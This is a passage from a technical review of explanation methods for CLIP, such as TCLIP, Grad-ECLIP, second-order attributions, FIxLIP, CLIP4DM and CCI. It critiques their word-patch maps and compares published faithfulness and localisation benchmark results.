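There are two other ways to get a text vector for "dog". One is to encode the word alone and take the end-token vector. CLIP's training did compare end-token vectors with images, so this vector is a better match for the shared space, but it contains nothing about the rest of the caption. Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to make maps for single verbs this way. The map for "holding" was brightest around a person's hands. The map for "standing" was brightest around the legs, but it was also bright on some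 sticks in the snow. These maps show how CLIP responds to a one-word text, which may differ from the word's effect in a sentence.

The other option is the vector of the whole caption, which is the only one of the three used to compute the caption's score, but no part of it belongs to a single word. One could isolate a word's effect by encoding the caption with and without it and comparing the two scores or maps. Both texts then have a real CLIP score, and the difference includes any effect the word has on later words. However, removing a word can leave an odd sentence.

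### Testing TCLIP's examples

For the caption "a woman with her dog and cat", Khan and Lee report that the map for "with" bridges the woman and her pets. But the vector at "with" depends only on the start token, "a", "woman" and "with". The caption "a woman with an umbrella" would give the same map for "with" on the same photograph, so the map can't show that CLIP linked the pets to the woman.

The map for "with" could still show a looser association, such as "a woman with" matching whatever is next to a woman. Testing this would require photographs of a woman alone, and maps for other words put in place of "with", as in "a woman and" or "a woman the". If those maps also highlight the area beside her, the map for "with" doesn't reflect the word's meaning.

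Khan and Lee also find distinct maps for "left" and "right". In a caption such as "a dog to the left of a cat", the vector at "left" contains information about the dog but none about the cat, so the map may be bright on the left of the picture because the dog is there. Mirroring the photograph would test this. If the bright area moves to the right with the dog, the map reflects the noun, and if it stays on the left, the map reflects a position. Neither result would show that CLIP had compared the dog's position with the cat's.

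When they reversed the order of the prompt, the nouns' maps stayed on the right objects, which they call order invariance. We would expect this if each noun's vector mostly reflects the noun itself. A model that ignored word order would also pass this test, so the result is not evidence that CLIP represents the relation.

For "joyful" and "vibrant", TCLIP highlighted things like fireworks and city lights. These are also the most conspicuous things in such pictures, so TCLIP might highlight them for any adjective. There was no control with an opposite word in the same position, such as "gloomy" for "joyful". For "minimalist", TCLIP highlighted empty space, but direct similarity maps often favour the background anyway, so this word needs the same control, with "cluttered" as the opposite.

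Zhao and colleagues found evidence that location words contribute little to CLIP's matching. On 50 images of coloured solids from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated test scenes, they compared Grad-ECLIP's maps for texts like "red object" and "left object" with the outlines of the correct objects. The average cosine between map and outline was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the object. TCLIP can draw a clear map for "left" even if the word has almost no effect on the score, because it scales and displays each word's cosines separately.

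### Why the table does not add up to the score

Khan and Lee describe their table as decomposing the CLIP score into a grid of word–patch matches. The entries of a decomposition would have to add up to the score, at least after some fixed scaling, and TCLIP's entries don't. If all 294 cosines for a six-word caption and 49 patches were 0.2, their sum would be 58.8, but a CLIP score cannot exceed 1. Averaging them avoids this problem but still leaves out how much each word and patch counts toward the score.

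In the three-patch example, suppose the text is just "dog grass" and the end token is a weighted sum of the two word vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The image vector is still (−1.7, 3.1). The next table compares TCLIP's cosines with the true shares of the score for two sets of text weights.

| Word and patch | TCLIP's cosine | Share of the score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Share of the score, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
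|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", A | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| "dog", B | 0.96 | 0.143 | 0.249 |
| "dog", C | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| "grass", A | 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| "grass", B | 0.60 | 0.089 | 0.017 |
| "grass", C | 0.60 | 0.313 | 0.060 |
| Sum | 3.96 | 0.680 | 0.468 |

The cosines add up to 3.96 and average 0.66 in both cases, but the score falls from 0.68 to 0.47. The most important pair also changes, from "grass" and C to "dog" and B. TCLIP's highest cosine is for "dog" and A, which is not the most important pair in either case.

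The shares in this example come from splitting both encoders' vectors in the way that Gandelsman and colleagues split the image vector. If $c_i$ is the contribution of patch $i$ to the image vector $u$, and $d_j$ is what the end token receives from word $j$ through attention, summed over the layers and projected into the shared space, then

$$u\cdot w = \sum_i\sum_j c_i\cdot d_j + \text{remainder}$$

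The remainder contains every product that involves a feed-forward block, the class token's own part, or the start and end tokens. It could be large, since most of the end token's last-layer attention goes to the start token. But the table's entries would add up to a known part of the score, and computing them would require only a forward pass.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) tests the plain table on real photographs. One of its baselines multiplies the projected final vectors of words and patches, using OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and captions from COCO. Removing patches in the table's ranked order gave an area under the curve of CLIP scores of 23.97, compared with 20.47 for a random order. A lower area means that the method found more important patches. Adding patches in the table's order gave an area of 16.24,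 compared with 20.47 for a random order, and in this test a higher area is better. The table was therefore worse than chance at finding the patches that the score depends on.

It did somewhat better with words. Removing words in the table's order gave an area of 1.15, compared with 1.31 for a random order.

The same baseline's brightest patch fell inside the named object's box in only 21.4% of cases. This weakens one possible explanation for TCLIP's good localisation, that the reversal doesn't affect the vectors of single words. Moeller and colleagues also used the vectors of single words, taken from within captions, and their result is close to the 19.9% that Liu and colleagues found with vectors for whole texts. The explanation could still be right, because TCLIP used ViT-B/32, shifted copies of the image and a different dataset.

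### Second-order attributions

A first-order method divides the score among the patches or among the words, while a second-order method gives a value to each word-patch pair. Moeller and colleagues compute such values from the derivatives of both encoders.

They start with two reference inputs that should carry no information, a black image $a_0$ and a text $b_0$ made only of padding. If scaling to length 1 counts as part of each encoder, the score of image $a$ and text $b$ is the dot product $s(a,b) = \hat{u}(a)\cdot\hat{w}(b)$. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

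$$\big(\hat{u}(a)-\hat{u}(a_0)\big)\cdot\big(\hat{w}(b)-\hat{w}(b_0)\big) = s(a,b)-s(a_0,b)-s(a,b_0)+s(a_0,b_0)$$

The next step is to split each bracket among its inputs with Integrated Gradients. For the image, the method moves in 50 equal steps along a straight line from the reference to the real input. At each step it computes how the image vector changes with each patch, and then it averages these derivatives:

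$$\delta_i = \left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50}\frac{\partial \hat{u}}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{a_0+\frac{n}{50}(a-a_0)}\right)(a_i-a_{0,i})$$

Here $a_i$ holds the numbers that represent patch $i$, and $\delta_i$ is a vector in the shared space. The same calculation on the text side gives a vector $\varepsilon_j$ for each word token. The value of a pair is

$$A_{ij} = \delta_i\cdot\varepsilon_j$$

A word's map consists of its values for all the patches, and a phrase's map is the sum of its words' maps. Unlike TCLIP's cosines, these values depend on how the end token uses the word in the complete caption. The derivative for "with" can therefore change when the caption goes on to mention an umbrella instead of pets, even though the vector at "with" stays the same.

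Apart from the error of using 50 steps, the pairs add up exactly to the four-term expression. They add up approximately to the CLIP score only if the three terms with a reference input are close to zero, as Moeller and colleagues assume. That assumption is doubtful for CLIP, which tends to give clearly positive cosines even to mismatched images and captions. Suppose the score is 0.28, the black image scores 0.18 with the caption, the photograph scores 0.17 with the padding, and the two references score 0.15 with each other. The pairs then add up to 0.28 − 0.18 − 0.17 + 0.15 = 0.08. This is the part of the score that depends on the image and text together, which may be more useful than the full score.

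In their tests, Moeller and colleagues applied the method to the vectors in the second-to-last layer of each encoder, because going back to the pixels takes a great deal of computation. A patch's value is therefore not strictly a value for its pixels. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the maps are guaranteed to be faithful.

The method still did far better than the plain table. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO, the brightest patch for a named object fell inside its box in 79.0% of cases. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves were 16.33 and 24.43, both better than a random order. Averaging along the path matters a great deal. Using a single derivative at the real input instead of 50 steps, which gives an older method called Interaction-CAM, put the brightest patch inside the box in 54.6% of cases and gave a deletion area of 21.04, slightly worse than random.

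A second experiment used photographs with two kinds of object, each appearing once. The value between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The value between its name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP can penalise mismatches as well as reward matches, although about a third of the mismatches had a value of zero or more. They also looked through about 200 of the worst maps for each of three models, and about half came from scenes whose contents usually occur together, such as bathrooms and sports grounds.

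They also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one and compared the values for the object's box before and after. In a small set of COCO captions that they edited by hand, the CLIP score and the value between the changed word and the box each fell in 95.2% of cases. In a second set, made with templates, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the value in 74.1%. This evidence is useful because the changed captions are still normal sentences, unlike photographs with missing patches. But it only tests the direction of the change in the value, not whether its size matches the change in the score.

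A full table takes a lot of computation. An ordinary backward pass differentiates one output number, and the image and text vectors of ViT-B/16 each have 512 coordinates, so 50 steps would take 25,600 backward passes per encoder without shortcuts. Each pass is short because it stops at the second-to-last layer, and the software can process many passes together.

### FIxLIP: pairs found by masking

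*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which finds word–patch values without derivatives. FIxLIP hides random sets of patches and words and records how the CLIP score changes. The method comes from game theory, where similar calculations divide a team's winnings among players who may do better together than apart.

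Let $V$ be the set of patches and words that remain visible, and $\nu(V)$ the CLIP score of what is left. FIxLIP approximates this score by a sum:

$$\nu(V) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i\in V} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq V} e_{ij}$$

The constant $e_0$ is the estimated score with everything hidden, $e_i$ is the effect of one patch or word by itself, and $e_{ij}$ is the additional effect of two together. A pair can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches.

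With one patch and one word, the four scores from the earlier example determine all the values. If the score is 0.15 with both hidden, 0.17 with only the patch visible, 0.18 with only the word visible and 0.28 with both visible, the constant is 0.15, the patch's own effect is 0.02, the word's is 0.03 and the pair's is 0.08. The second-order attributions of Moeller and colleagues keep only the pair's effect.

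Real inputs have too many possible masks to try them all, so FIxLIP samples masks and picks the values that minimise the average squared error. Each patch and word stays visible with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ all masks are equally likely, and at $p = 0.7$ the masks tend to leave more of the image and text visible. A higher $p$ therefore keeps the inputs closer to CLIP's training data, which addresses a common objection to methods that remove parts of the input.

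The method saves time by encoding images and texts separately, then comparing every image with every text. With 1,024 masked images and 2,048 masked texts, it gets about 2.1 million scores from only 3,072 encoder runs. Baniecki and colleagues use this number of scores in their main tests. They report that the approach made the model's part of the calculation more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about 5 times faster.

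Another difficulty is the number of pairs, which is 25,425 for 196 patches and 30 word tokens. FIxLIP can reduce this by keeping only the 72 patches and words with the largest individual effects, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or by keeping only the 5,880 pairs of a word and a patch. The first method could miss a pair whose members have little effect individually but a strong effect together.

To test whether a method can distinguish objects, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and wrote a text that named one to four of the objects. They measured the share of the total word–patch values that had the right sign, which is positive for a word and its own object and negative for a word and another object.

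| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Method of Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Random values would score 0.25. The low scores of GAME and Grad-ECLIP with four objects are unsurprising, because each produces one map for the whole text and the test requires a separate map for each word. The comparison omits the obvious alternative of running Grad-ECLIP four times, once for each name. It also assumes that CLIP should lower the score for every mismatched pair, so an accurate map of a model that ignores mismatches would lose points.

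Baniecki and colleagues also tested how well the values predict the scores of masked inputs. FIxLIP did best, partly because its values are chosen to predict these scores. The other methods had rank correlations of about 0.5 with the true scores. FIxLIP also outperformed the method of Moeller and colleagues in a deletion and insertion test that removes words and patches together. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the other method's omission of the effects of single words and patches, and of pairs within the image or within the text.

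A faithful word map may highlight an unexpected place. In one of their examples, a photograph of a doll, the strongest pair was the word "doll" and a patch containing the written word "dollar". A map that outlined the doll would localise it better but would not show that CLIP had responded to the lettering.

Neither method can fully test a relation such as "a woman with her dog", because both only handle pairs, and a full test would need at least the two nouns, the word "with" and two regions of the image. A high value for "with" on the patches between the woman and the dog would show that the word and those patches together raise the score, but not that the effect depends on the caption also naming the dog.

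### Deleting and inserting words

The simplest way to check a word's importance is to remove it and see how the score changes. Zhao and colleagues did this for the text version of Grad-ECLIP, which applies the method to the text encoder, with the end token in place of the class token. This version gives each word one value for its importance in matching the whole image, so it doesn't pair words with patches.

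The experiment removed five words from each COCO caption, one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured how often CLIP still matched the captions with the right images. It then built the captions up in the same order. The table shows the average accuracy at finding the right caption for an image.

| Method | Removing words (lower is better) | Adding words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
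| Raw attention | 0.492 | 0.033 |
| M2IB | 0.426 | 0.024 |
| Rollout | 0.239 | 0.207 |
| GAME | 0.208 | 0.230 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.177 | 0.254 |

Raw attention and M2IB seem to rank the words almost backwards, since CLIP could match almost none of the captions made from their top words. A large attention weight from the end token is therefore a poor sign that a word matters. Weighting the word tokens by attention, as Khan and Lee plan to do to improve TCLIP, could instead make it worse.

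Grad-ECLIP's result for text depends on combining several layers. The difference between the two accuracies was 0.011 with only the last layer, 0.077 with the last eight and 0.028 with all twelve. Much of the information from the words apparently reaches the end token before the last layer, so a method that uses only that layer misses most of the words' effect.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated the average importance of each of the 1,000 most common words in the COCO captions and compared it with people's ratings of how concrete the words are. More concrete words tended to be more important, and concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation in importance ($r^2 = 0.32$). A word's importance had no clear relationship with its frequency in a large collection of web text. By this measure, words like "with" usually matter less than words like "dog", and TCLIP's maps can't show this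 difference.

### Adding the maps of two words

If each word has its own effect on the score, the map for a phrase might be the sum of the maps for its words. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 60 random COCO photographs, half paired with adjective-noun phrases and half with verb-noun phrases. Each photograph had one matching and one mismatching phrase, such as "young horse" and "white horse" for a photograph of a young brown horse. They made Grad-ECLIP maps for each word alone and for the phrase. They then combined the word maps in three ways and computed the cosine between each combined map and the phrase's map.

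| Combination of the word maps | Matching adjective and noun | Matching verb and noun | Mismatching adjective and noun | Mismatching verb and noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Higher value at each point | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

Adding the words' maps reproduces the phrase's map almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP splits a phrase into words and adds up their effects. The result fits this view, but it is weaker evidence than the high cosines make it seem, because Grad-ECLIP's maps have no negative values, and such maps tend to have high cosines even when they are unrelated. For example, two grids filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. The noun's map alone may also be almost as close to the phrase's map as the sum is, and their plot shows this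 for the mismatching cases.

Part of the result follows from how Grad-ECLIP works. For a given image, only the gradient depends on the text, and the gradient of the cosine with respect to the image vector is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{\hat{w}-(\hat{u}\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{u}}{\|u\|}$$

Every term contains the text vector $\hat{w}$ exactly once, so before the method removes negative values, the map for a weighted sum of two text vectors is the same weighted sum of their maps. The test therefore mostly measures whether the text encoder's vector for "young horse" is close to a mixture of its vectors for "young" and "horse". If all text vectors have a large part in common, their maps will also be more alike. Adding the map of a random word to the noun's map would be a useful control.

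Adding an adjective or verb that matched the image usually raised the score above that of the noun alone, and words with higher scores of their own tended to produce phrases with higher scores ($R^2 = 0.61$). When the added word didn't match, the phrase scored about the same as the noun or slightly lower, and its score was only weakly related to the word's own ($R^2 = 0.11$). So when a picture contains a horse but no white one, CLIP seems to respond to "white horse" mostly as it does to "horse".

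The experiment encoded each word as a separate text. It did not test the vectors that TCLIP takes from inside a sentence, which may combine differently.

### Negative scores for words that do not fit

A word can also lower the score. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find mistakes in captions. In its example, the only wrong word in the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope" is "snowboard", but a single CLIP score can't show that.

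Their method, CLIP4DM, adapts GAME to the text encoder but keeps the negative products of attention weight and derivative that GAME removes. It also averages the layers instead of multiplying them together, because multiplying two negative values would give a positive one. With $\alpha_{ej}^{\ell,h}$ for the end token's attention to word token $j$, the token's value is

$$R_j = \frac{1}{3H}\sum_{\ell=L_T-2}^{L_T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{ej}^{\ell,h}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_{ej}^{\ell,h}}$$

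The sum covers the last three text layers. A negative value means that more attention to the token would lower the CLIP score. The software averages the values of a word's tokens and marks the word as wrong if the result is below a small negative threshold.

Nam and colleagues tested this on FOIL, a set of COCO captions in which someone replaced one object with a similar one. The word with the lowest value was the wrong one in 73.2% of captions with ViT-B/32 and 83.6% with the larger ViT-H/14. On nocaps-FOIL, which includes objects less common in COCO, the figures were 60.3% and 71.6%. ALOHa, a method that combines several other models and needs correct captions for comparison, reached 40.0% on FOIL and 45.2% on nocaps-FOIL.

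Captions written by AI models were harder for CLIP4DM. People marked the errors in 400 of these captions, and CLIP4DM picked out an error 19.3% of the time with the smaller model and 34.8% with the larger one.

On nocaps-FOIL they also tried deleting each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal raised the score most. This found the wrong word in 56.6% of captions, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM, and took about ten times as long. Their text describes deletion as more accurate, but their table shows the opposite. Deletion measures a word's actual effect on the score, so its lower accuracy shows that finding the wrong word is a different task from measuring each word's effect. Removing "snowboard" also leaves a broken sentence, which may lower the score even though the word was wrong.

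CLIP4DM works much better for some kinds of word than others. On 955 prompts and generated images with errors marked by people, it found 33.7% of the wrong nouns, 20.5% of the wrong verbs and 13.0% of the wrong prepositions. Only 27.8% of the prepositions it marked as wrong really were. Nam and colleagues attribute this to known weaknesses of CLIP. If CLIP's score barely changes when a preposition is wrong, no faithful method can find the mistake from the score. In that case, a sharp heatmap for "with" is no evidence that the word affected the score.

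## Which maps do better in tests, and what do they cost?

The ranking of relevance maps depends on the test. Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients, puts the brightest point of its map on the named object far more often than CLIP Surgery, which doesn't use gradients. But CLIP Surgery's bright areas match the object's outline better. Most published rankings also come from researchers comparing their own method with others.

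### What each test measures

Four common tests measure localisation. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of a map lies on the object. The energy pointing game measures how much of the map's total brightness lies on the object. If $m_k$ is the value at pixel $k$, with no negative values, and $G$ is the set of pixels inside the object's outline, the result is

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in G} m_k}{\sum_k m_k}$$

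Mask overlap is the intersection over union between the object and the pixels marked by thresholding the map. Box accuracy is the share of cases in which a box drawn around the largest connected group of marked pixels overlaps the true box by at least a set level, often 0.5.

Suppose an image has four patches and the object covers two of them. A map gives the object's patches 0.9 and 0.3, and the background patches 0.5 and 0.3. The brightest patch is on the object, so the pointing game counts a hit. The energy score is 1.2/2.0 = 0.60. A threshold of 0.4 marks one object patch and one background patch, for an overlap of 1/3. A threshold of 0.2 raises the overlap to 1/2, but it marks the whole image and so no longer locates the object. Subtracting 0.3 from every value raises the energy score to 0.75 without changing the order of the patches.

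Deletion and insertion measure faithfulness by removing or adding pixels in order of their brightness on the map. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, each of 100 steps changes 0.5% of the pixels, and insertion starts from an empty image. With $A_n^{\text{del}}$ and $A_n^{\text{ins}}$ for CLIP's accuracy after step $n$, the combined score is

$$\text{IMD} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\left(A_n^{\text{ins}} - A_n^{\text{del}}\right)$$

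IMD stands for "insertion minus deletion", and a higher value is better.

Accuracy is a slightly odd measure for a map of a single CLIP score. If removing a patch lowered the scores of all 1,000 ImageNet categories equally, accuracy would stay the same, even though the patch had affected the score being explained. Other tests track the score itself, but Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that these can't show whether a map explains why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". Fur, for example, may raise the scores of both breeds.

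### How blanked pixels and centred objects distort the results

A program can't remove a pixel from a photograph without putting something in its place. A black or noisy patch may cause the model to make errors because the picture no longer resembles its training data. Accuracy then falls whichever patches the program covers, and good maps score no better than random ones.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in several ways, including one that leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from attending to the chosen patches. The table shows the model's average confidence during deletion, where lower is better.

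| Order of removal | Extreme dark value | Darkest value in the scan | Extreme bright value | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

An unsuitable filling can hide the difference between a good map and a random one. The two best methods beat a random order by 0.176 with attention blocked, but by less than 0.01 with the extreme dark value. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the filling, but that result is weaker because the two leaders are nearly tied in every column.

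Elisha and colleagues also tried black pixels, blur and noise on ordinary photographs with four image classifiers, and found the same trends each time. The two results are compatible, because the extreme values in the MRI study lay outside the range of any real scan, while black is a normal colour in a photograph. Neither study used CLIP, so the best filling for CLIP is still unknown.

Rankings also don't carry over well from one model to another. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on the MRI model but came last of five on a ViT-B classifier in the tests by Elisha and colleagues.

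Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed map with a bright spot at the centre would score many hits in the pointing game without using the image or the text. It would also do fairly well in deletion, since removing the middle of the picture often removes the subject. The effect should be strongest on ImageNet, where one large object often fills much of the picture. It should be weaker on COCO, where objects cover only 4.9% of the image on average, according to the supplement to *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022).

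A simple control would be to score the fixed central spot as if it were another method. The comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and by Khan and Lee don't include this control, so their pointing scores may partly reflect a bias towards the centre.

### Grad-ECLIP against forward maps and older gradient maps

Zhao and colleagues ran their comparison on ViT-B/16. The faithfulness tests used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with the true label as the text. The localisation tests used 12,419 images from ImageNet-S with outlined objects. The last row shows Grad-ECLIP without its loosened attention weights, so every patch has the same spatial weight.

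| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | IMD | Pointing game | Energy | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.125 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.147 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.089 |
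| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP, equal weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.331 |

Grad-ECLIP has the highest IMD, but its lead over CLIP Surgery comes from deletion. The two score almost the same on insertion (0.384 against 0.383). When a prediction counts as correct if the true category is among CLIP's top five, CLIP Surgery is slightly ahead on insertion (0.602 against 0.599).

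The table also shows that gradients don't guarantee faithfulness. MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery, which need no gradients, both have a higher IMD than Grad-CAM, M2IB and GAME.

On COCO captions, Grad-ECLIP's lead over MaskCLIP is smaller. Its IMD was 0.033 against MaskCLIP's 0.010 for finding the right image, and 0.051 against 0.038 for finding the right caption. (Zhao and colleagues' table of differences seems to have two columns swapped, so the figures for finding captions here are insertion minus deletion.) With equal weights, Grad-ECLIP's scores fell to 0.001 and −0.009, below MaskCLIP's. So the lead depends on the attention weights, which are calculated from queries and keys that an ordinary forward pass already produces.

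The comparison leaves out the patch contributions of Gandelsman and colleagues. This is a serious gap, because that forward map uses both the attention weights and the values and is mathematically the closest to Grad-ECLIP. So although Grad-ECLIP beats several forward maps, the results don't show that a faithful map needs a backward pass.

Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for their lead in IMD. Their test treats the 100 steps of a curve as separate observations, although each step's image differs from the last by only 0.5% of the pixels. The p-values overstate the evidence, but the gap between 0.137 and 0.070 is still too large to be chance with 50,000 images.

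Mask overlap is the hardest column to interpret. A map that marks the whole picture scores the object's share of the area, which was about 28% in the fifty-category version of ImageNet-S. If the objects in the full set are about as large, Grad-ECLIP's 0.287 is no better than marking everything. CLIP Surgery scored 62.41% on the smaller set in its own paper, but 34.7% here. The thresholds and images differ between studies, so overlap scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

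### A study with 34 people

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether Grad-ECLIP helps people predict what CLIP will do. Each of 34 participants saw ten images, each with two captions, and guessed which caption CLIP would score higher. The first five images came without explanations, and the last five came with Grad-ECLIP's explanations for both captions. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, or from about 3.4 to 4 correct answers out of five on average.

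The reported result is $t(33) = 1.904$ with $p = 0.032$. That p-value matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether explanations help. A two-sided test, which also checks whether they mislead people, gives about 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A bigger problem is that everyone did the task without explanations first, so by the second half they had more practice and had seen more examples of CLIP's scores. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that the explanations couldn't influence the first set of answers, and they balanced which images appeared in which half. But without a group that saw no explanations in either half, we can't tell how much of any improvement came from practice alone. The study also didn't include any other kind of map, so it can't show that Grad-ECLIP helps more than a forward map would.

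### Methods that hide parts of the image

Perturbation methods measure the effect of hiding image parts directly. RISE covers the photograph with thousands of random masks $M_1, \dots, M_K$, each of which leaves some areas visible. It runs CLIP on every masked copy and adds up the masks, weighted by the resulting scores:

$$m \propto \sum_{k=1}^{K} s(I \odot M_k, T)\, M_k$$

RISE makes an area bright if the score tends to be high when that area is visible. It only needs the final score, so it works even when the user can't see inside the model. However, it needs many random masks to produce a clear map. Zhao and colleagues judged RISE's maps the worst in their visual comparison, but they left RISE out of their faithfulness and localisation tests because of the computation it requires.

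ScoreCAM replaces the random masks with patterns from the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to different parts of the picture. It masks the image with each channel's pattern, computes the CLIP score of the result, and uses that score as the channel's weight in the final map. In RN50x16, CLIP's second-largest ResNet, this means testing 3,072 channels. gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick about 300 promising channels and tests only those. Chen and colleagues report that it performs about as well as ScoreCAM and runs 8 to 10 times faster.

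The method of Agarwal and colleagues, called CCI, hides a few large regions. It groups patches with similar vectors into clusters, seven in their examples. For each cluster in turn, it runs CLIP again and blocks all attention to that cluster's patches in every layer and head. The fall in the CLIP score, $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$, measures how much the score depends on cluster $k$. The cluster's patches all receive the value

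$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

Blocking attention in every layer also stops other patches from passing on the hidden patches' information. CCI can therefore capture the indirect effects that patch contributions leave out, and there is no need to choose a colour for blanked pixels. It needs no gradients, and seven clusters take eight forward passes.

The formula can reverse the map when hiding some clusters raises the score. For example, changes of 0.02 and −0.03 sum to −0.01, which gives weights of −2 and 3. The region that raised the score then has a negative value, and the region that lowered it is the brightest. Dividing by the sum of the absolute changes would avoid this.

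Agarwal and colleagues tested CCI themselves on ViT-B/16. The first two columns show ImageNet results with the true label, and the last two show how well CLIP finds the right COCO image for a caption.

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | COCO deletion | COCO insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
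| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 | 0.181 |

CCI's IMD on ImageNet is 0.237, compared with 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP. If this result holds up, the most faithful map in these comparisons needs no backward pass. Agarwal and colleagues probably copied the other methods' scores from Zhao and colleagues, since the numbers match. Agarwal and colleagues filled deleted pixels with random noise, and if Zhao and colleagues filled them differently, that difference could explain part of CCI's lead. Running both methods with the same code would settle this.

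CCI also has a natural advantage in deletion tests because it builds its map by removing regions and measuring how the score changes. The test is only partly circular, since CCI blocks attention while the test changes pixels. But CCI's maps lack detail. Every patch in a cluster has the same value, so the map can't show which part of a region matters most.

### TCLIP's claims

Khan and Lee call TCLIP's score of 0.775 in the pointing game a new state of the art, but their table omits Grad-ECLIP, which scored 0.890 on the same dataset. Their scores for the other seven methods match those reported by Zhao and colleagues, cut off after the third decimal. Khan and Lee therefore almost certainly took them from Zhao and colleagues' table, which includes Grad-ECLIP's higher score. They include Grad-ECLIP in their next table, on segmentation.

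The table below lists the results. Average precision measures how well a map's values separate object pixels from background pixels across all thresholds.

| Test on ImageNet-S | TCLIP (ViT-B/32) | Grad-ECLIP (ViT-B/16) | CLIP Surgery (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.775 | 0.890 | 0.576 |
| Energy | 0.445 | 0.600 | 0.398 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.755 |
| Average precision | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.461 |
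| Mask overlap | 0.382 | 0.287 | 0.347 |

TCLIP leads in average precision and mask overlap, but its claim to the best score is wrong for the pointing game and the energy test. Average precision is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on one threshold. Khan and Lee don't state which threshold they used for mask overlap, and a better threshold could raise that score without improving the map.

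Even these leads don't show that cosines between words and patches work better than the other methods. TCLIP used ViT-B/32 and averaged over 25 shifted copies of each image, whereas the other results come from ViT-B/16 and a single copy. ViT-B/32's coarser grid may have hurt TCLIP, and the averaging may have helped it. A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same model, with and without the shifted copies.

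The box test on COCO mixes models too. The table shows the share of boxes that overlap the true box by more than 0.5.

| Method | Model | Box accuracy | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 11.59% | 1 | 1 |
| RISE | RN50x16 | 7.26% | 8,001 | 0 |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 20.43% | 3,073 | 0 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 12.73% | 301 | 1 |
| GAME | ViT-B/32 | 12.82% | 1 | 1 |
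| TCLIP | ViT-B/32 | 19.07% | 25 | 0 |

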